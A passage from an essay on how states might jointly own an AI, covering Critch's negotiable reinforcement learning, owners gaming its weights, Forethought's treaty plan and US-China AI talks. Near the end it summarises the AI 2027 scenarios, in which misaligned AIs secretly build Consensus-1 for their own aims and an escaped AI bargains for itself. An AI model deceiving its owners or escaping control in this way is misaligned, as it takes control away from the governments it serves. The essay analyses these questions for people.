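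His point about priors supports negotiable reinforcement learning, since it explains how informed owners could still disagree, but his point about common knowledge weakens it, because his own theorem assumes common knowledge too. If most lasting disagreements are partly misunderstandings, a joint AI may settle bets between owners who did not know what they were betting on. For example, A's 70 per cent might refer to rainfall and B's 40 per cent to the level of the river. The states could clear that up by stating their forecasts as gauge readings, but they would find it harder to agree on what counts as serious damage to a region's farming.

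Critch also conceded to Filan that no physical being can be a perfect Bayesian, because the calculations would never end. People and computers can revise their beliefs by reasoning further, without observing anything new, and he called it a major shortcoming that the framework doesn't allow for this. If B's statisticians reexamined the old river data and changed their minds, the AI would keep using the forecast B had abandoned unless the treaty allowed amendments.

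### What changes if the states share information first

If two states pool what they know before they sign, they have less to bet on. Suppose each sets its forecast of a wet spring halfway between the probability its own evidence supports and its partner's final forecast. State A's evidence supports 70 per cent and state B's supports 40. The only pair of forecasts that satisfies both rules is 60 per cent for A and 50 for B. After a wet spring, A's weight would then rise from 0.5 to 0.55, instead of the 0.64 it would have reached without the exchange.

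Critch suggested a procedure of this sort, in which each owner states its forecast as a function of the other's and a mathematical method finds a stable pair. He noted that there may be more than one such pair. If A and B each deferred completely to the other, any forecast they shared would be stable, and the procedure would not help them choose one.

A state with better information could ask for more starting weight in exchange for sharing it. If A accepted 0.45 instead of 0.5 to see B's snow surveys, it might lose nothing at first, since on the earlier menu the AI carries out the compromise at any weight between 0.3 and 0.7, though A would have less room for later losses. But A would have to agree on how much weight to give up before seeing the surveys, and once it had seen them, it would have little reason to give up any.

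Intelligence services face a harder problem, because a forecast can reveal the secret evidence behind it. By the end of the exchange about the laboratory, B had learned exactly what A's satellites had shown, though A had only announced the same fraction twice. States that know each other's methods well enough to reach common knowledge may therefore be unable to keep their evidence secret. They could give the evidence only to the joint AI and let it work out a common forecast, but they would have to trust the AI with their secrets before agreeing on its aims.

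### Claims that the AI cannot check

No government could write down a utility for every possible outcome, so the AI would have to learn its owners' aims, and probably their forecasts as well. Critch points to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to serve a person's aims without knowing them at first. The person has a strong reason to teach the robot well, because it is working toward the result they want, but that reason is much weaker when the robot has a second owner who wants something else.

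Each owner gains if the AI overestimates how much a decision matters to that owner. Suppose a release of water is worth 10 to A but would harm B by 4 through damage to fisheries that the AI cannot observe. With equal weights, the AI should release the water. If B claims that the harm is 12, the AI holds the water back, because under negotiable reinforcement learning it judges B's interests by B's own model. An owner that misreports its forecast of the gauge readings risks losing weight in the AI's decisions, but no reading will count against B's claim about the fisheries. An AI that averaged B's figure with an honest estimate of 4 from A would put the harm at 8 and release the water, so B would have to claim more than 16 to stop it. Economists have studied such incentives for decades, and Critch recommends their work as a starting point, but one result he cites is discouraging. Roger Myerson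 and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether they have anything to gain from trading, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile trade.

### Owners who keep acting in the world

In the theorem's formal model, only the AI chooses actions. In practice, states will also act, and some of their actions will affect what the AI observes. Suppose A has a small reservoir upstream of the shared dam. In a dry spring, A could release enough water for the gauge to record a wet spring. The reading would be accurate, so an inspection of the instruments would find nothing wrong, but A would end the season with a weight of 0.64 instead of 0.33.

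B might anticipate this and raise its forecast of a high reading to 70 per cent, and A would then gain nothing by releasing the water. If B raised its forecast to 90 per cent, A could gain by holding water back. Each state's best forecast depends on what the other will do, which depends partly on the forecasts. The owners can include each other's behaviour in their models, but the theorem provides no method for predicting a partner that is trying to make their forecasts wrong.

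The treaty could let the weights change only in response to things that neither owner can influence, such as rainfall measured by a third country's satellites. That might be enough for an AI that runs a dam. A more powerful AI would be monitoring economies and armies, which states influence all the time. If one state had given a border clash a much higher probability than its partner did, it could increase its weight by starting one.

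### What the proposals of 2025 and 2026 contain

Forethought's plan of January 2026, which includes a draft treaty, avoids most of these difficulties because states would not have to supply utilities or forecasts. The United States and eight allies would found an organisation to build artificial general intelligence "for the benefit of all humanity". Members would vote in proportion to their equity, and a simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Members would decide this way on the constraints for the document that describes how the AI should behave. For example, the constraints should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

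The two-thirds rule may restrain the United States less than it appears to. The United States would own 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries that keep to its limits on training, and offers the remaining 23 per cent in stages to later buyers, including companies, which would get no vote. If companies bought all 23 per cent, and only voting shares counted towards the total, the United States would hold at least 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to meet the two-thirds threshold alone. Its partners would then have to rely on the requirement that two thirds of the founders agree, which the draft treaty leaves out.

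Shares would change as new members bought equity, and the states would replace the whole arrangement within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought takes this idea from Intelsat, the satellite organisation. According to Forethought's report on Intelsat, the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40 per cent. Everyone had expected America's technical lead to shrink, so its allies had little to lose by waiting. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade over AI if it expects its lead to grow.

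The plan has no rule for what the AI should do when its members want different things. A ban on loyalty to any one country rules out an AI that serves only the United States, but it allows almost any division of the benefits. The members would have to either vote on each conflict or write a specification general enough for all of them to accept and leave the AI to interpret it.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses countries that might otherwise have to depend on American or Chinese systems. According to the Paris Peace Forum's summary of its findings, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The paper proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, talent and data to build competitive models together. Its precedents are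 the European physics laboratory CERN and the European aircraft maker Airbus.

States that build a model together do not necessarily have a joint AI. If every member can run its own copy, each can instruct that copy to pursue its own aims, and nobody has to weigh one state's aims against another's. The members would still have to agree on what the model should refuse to do and how to share the computers. For example, the "Airbus for AI" that Taylor and Tan (2025) describe in the Dhaka Courier would be an international laboratory that trains open-source models and gives them away for many different groups to build on.

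Such a consortium might also struggle to keep up with American companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* notes that five of them expect to spend more than 700 billion dollars on capital projects in 2026, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match this. It recommends that these countries concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than cost. Managing a dam shared by two countries would be one such use.

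The closest description of a true joint AI is fictional. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, the United States and China end an arms race in 2029 by replacing their separate AIs with a common successor, Consensus-1. The two countries' AIs design it together, ostensibly to help America, China and everyone else flourish, but both AIs are misaligned and build it to serve their own aims instead.

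Even an honest version of the deal would need a rule for choosing between the two countries when their interests conflict, and the account of the deal gives none. An AI that put a weight of 0.8 on America's utility and 0.2 on China's would want both to flourish, but if it had to choose between serving America fully, serving China fully, and carrying out the compromise worth 7 to each, it would serve America fully.

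In the scenario, two states with well-aligned AIs could make such a swap without trusting each other by replacing their systems gradually, under monitoring. If one state broke the deal when the swap was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight both its rival and the part of its own infrastructure that already ran the treaty's AI. Cheating would therefore become riskier as the swap went on, though gradual replacement offers little protection at the start.

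*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a follow-up from early 2026, replaces the vague common goal with fixed shares. Three AIs divide the resources of space. The Chinese system gets 50 per cent, an escaped American one gets 25 per cent, and a third that serves the United States and its allies gets 25 per cent. They build Consensus-1 to enforce the division. The parties don't need a common scale of utility, because each does what it likes with its own share. The third AI accepts less than its strength would justify because it most wants to avoid war. The Chinese government ends up with nothing because the AI it relied on was bargaining for itself.

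Fixed shares suit resources that the parties can use separately, but they don't help two states decide how high to keep the water in a shared reservoir or whether a joint defence system should fire. In the same story, the US government gives its closest allies votes on a committee that oversees its AI, but only for a list of high-stakes decisions, while the Americans alone vote on everyday development.

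### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and established a new dialogue in September 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the dialogue's first session had just taken place, even though President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. At the White House that week, President Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In China's account of the meeting, described by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

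The American and Chinese governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, to meet again by November and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the American text refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese text to AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" and uses it for AI in general. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed superintelligence without defining it, BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Critch had this kind of gap in mind when he doubted that people who disagree know what they disagree about. If the two governments have different ideas of which events count as incidents, one may not report an event that the other expects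 to hear about.

The Shenzhen meeting produced an agreement on "minimum guardrails". The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the United States and China are still competing for supremacy in AI.

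These guardrails are for systems that each country builds and owns separately. The announced terms would give neither government a share in the other's AI or a vote on its aims. A jointly owned system would require the two countries to share advanced AI chips, or at least their use, but the United States tightened its limits on exporting them to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

Research institutions have moved closer to building an AI model together. The AI Alliance, a non-profit consortium founded by IBM and Meta, is testing whether a worldwide network can develop a frontier-scale model without concentrating the work in one laboratory. About 30 researchers and representatives met in Paris in May 2026 to plan the project, according to *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition*. Their organisations included Switzerland's Apertus, India's BharatGen,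 AI Singapore and a university in the United Arab Emirates.
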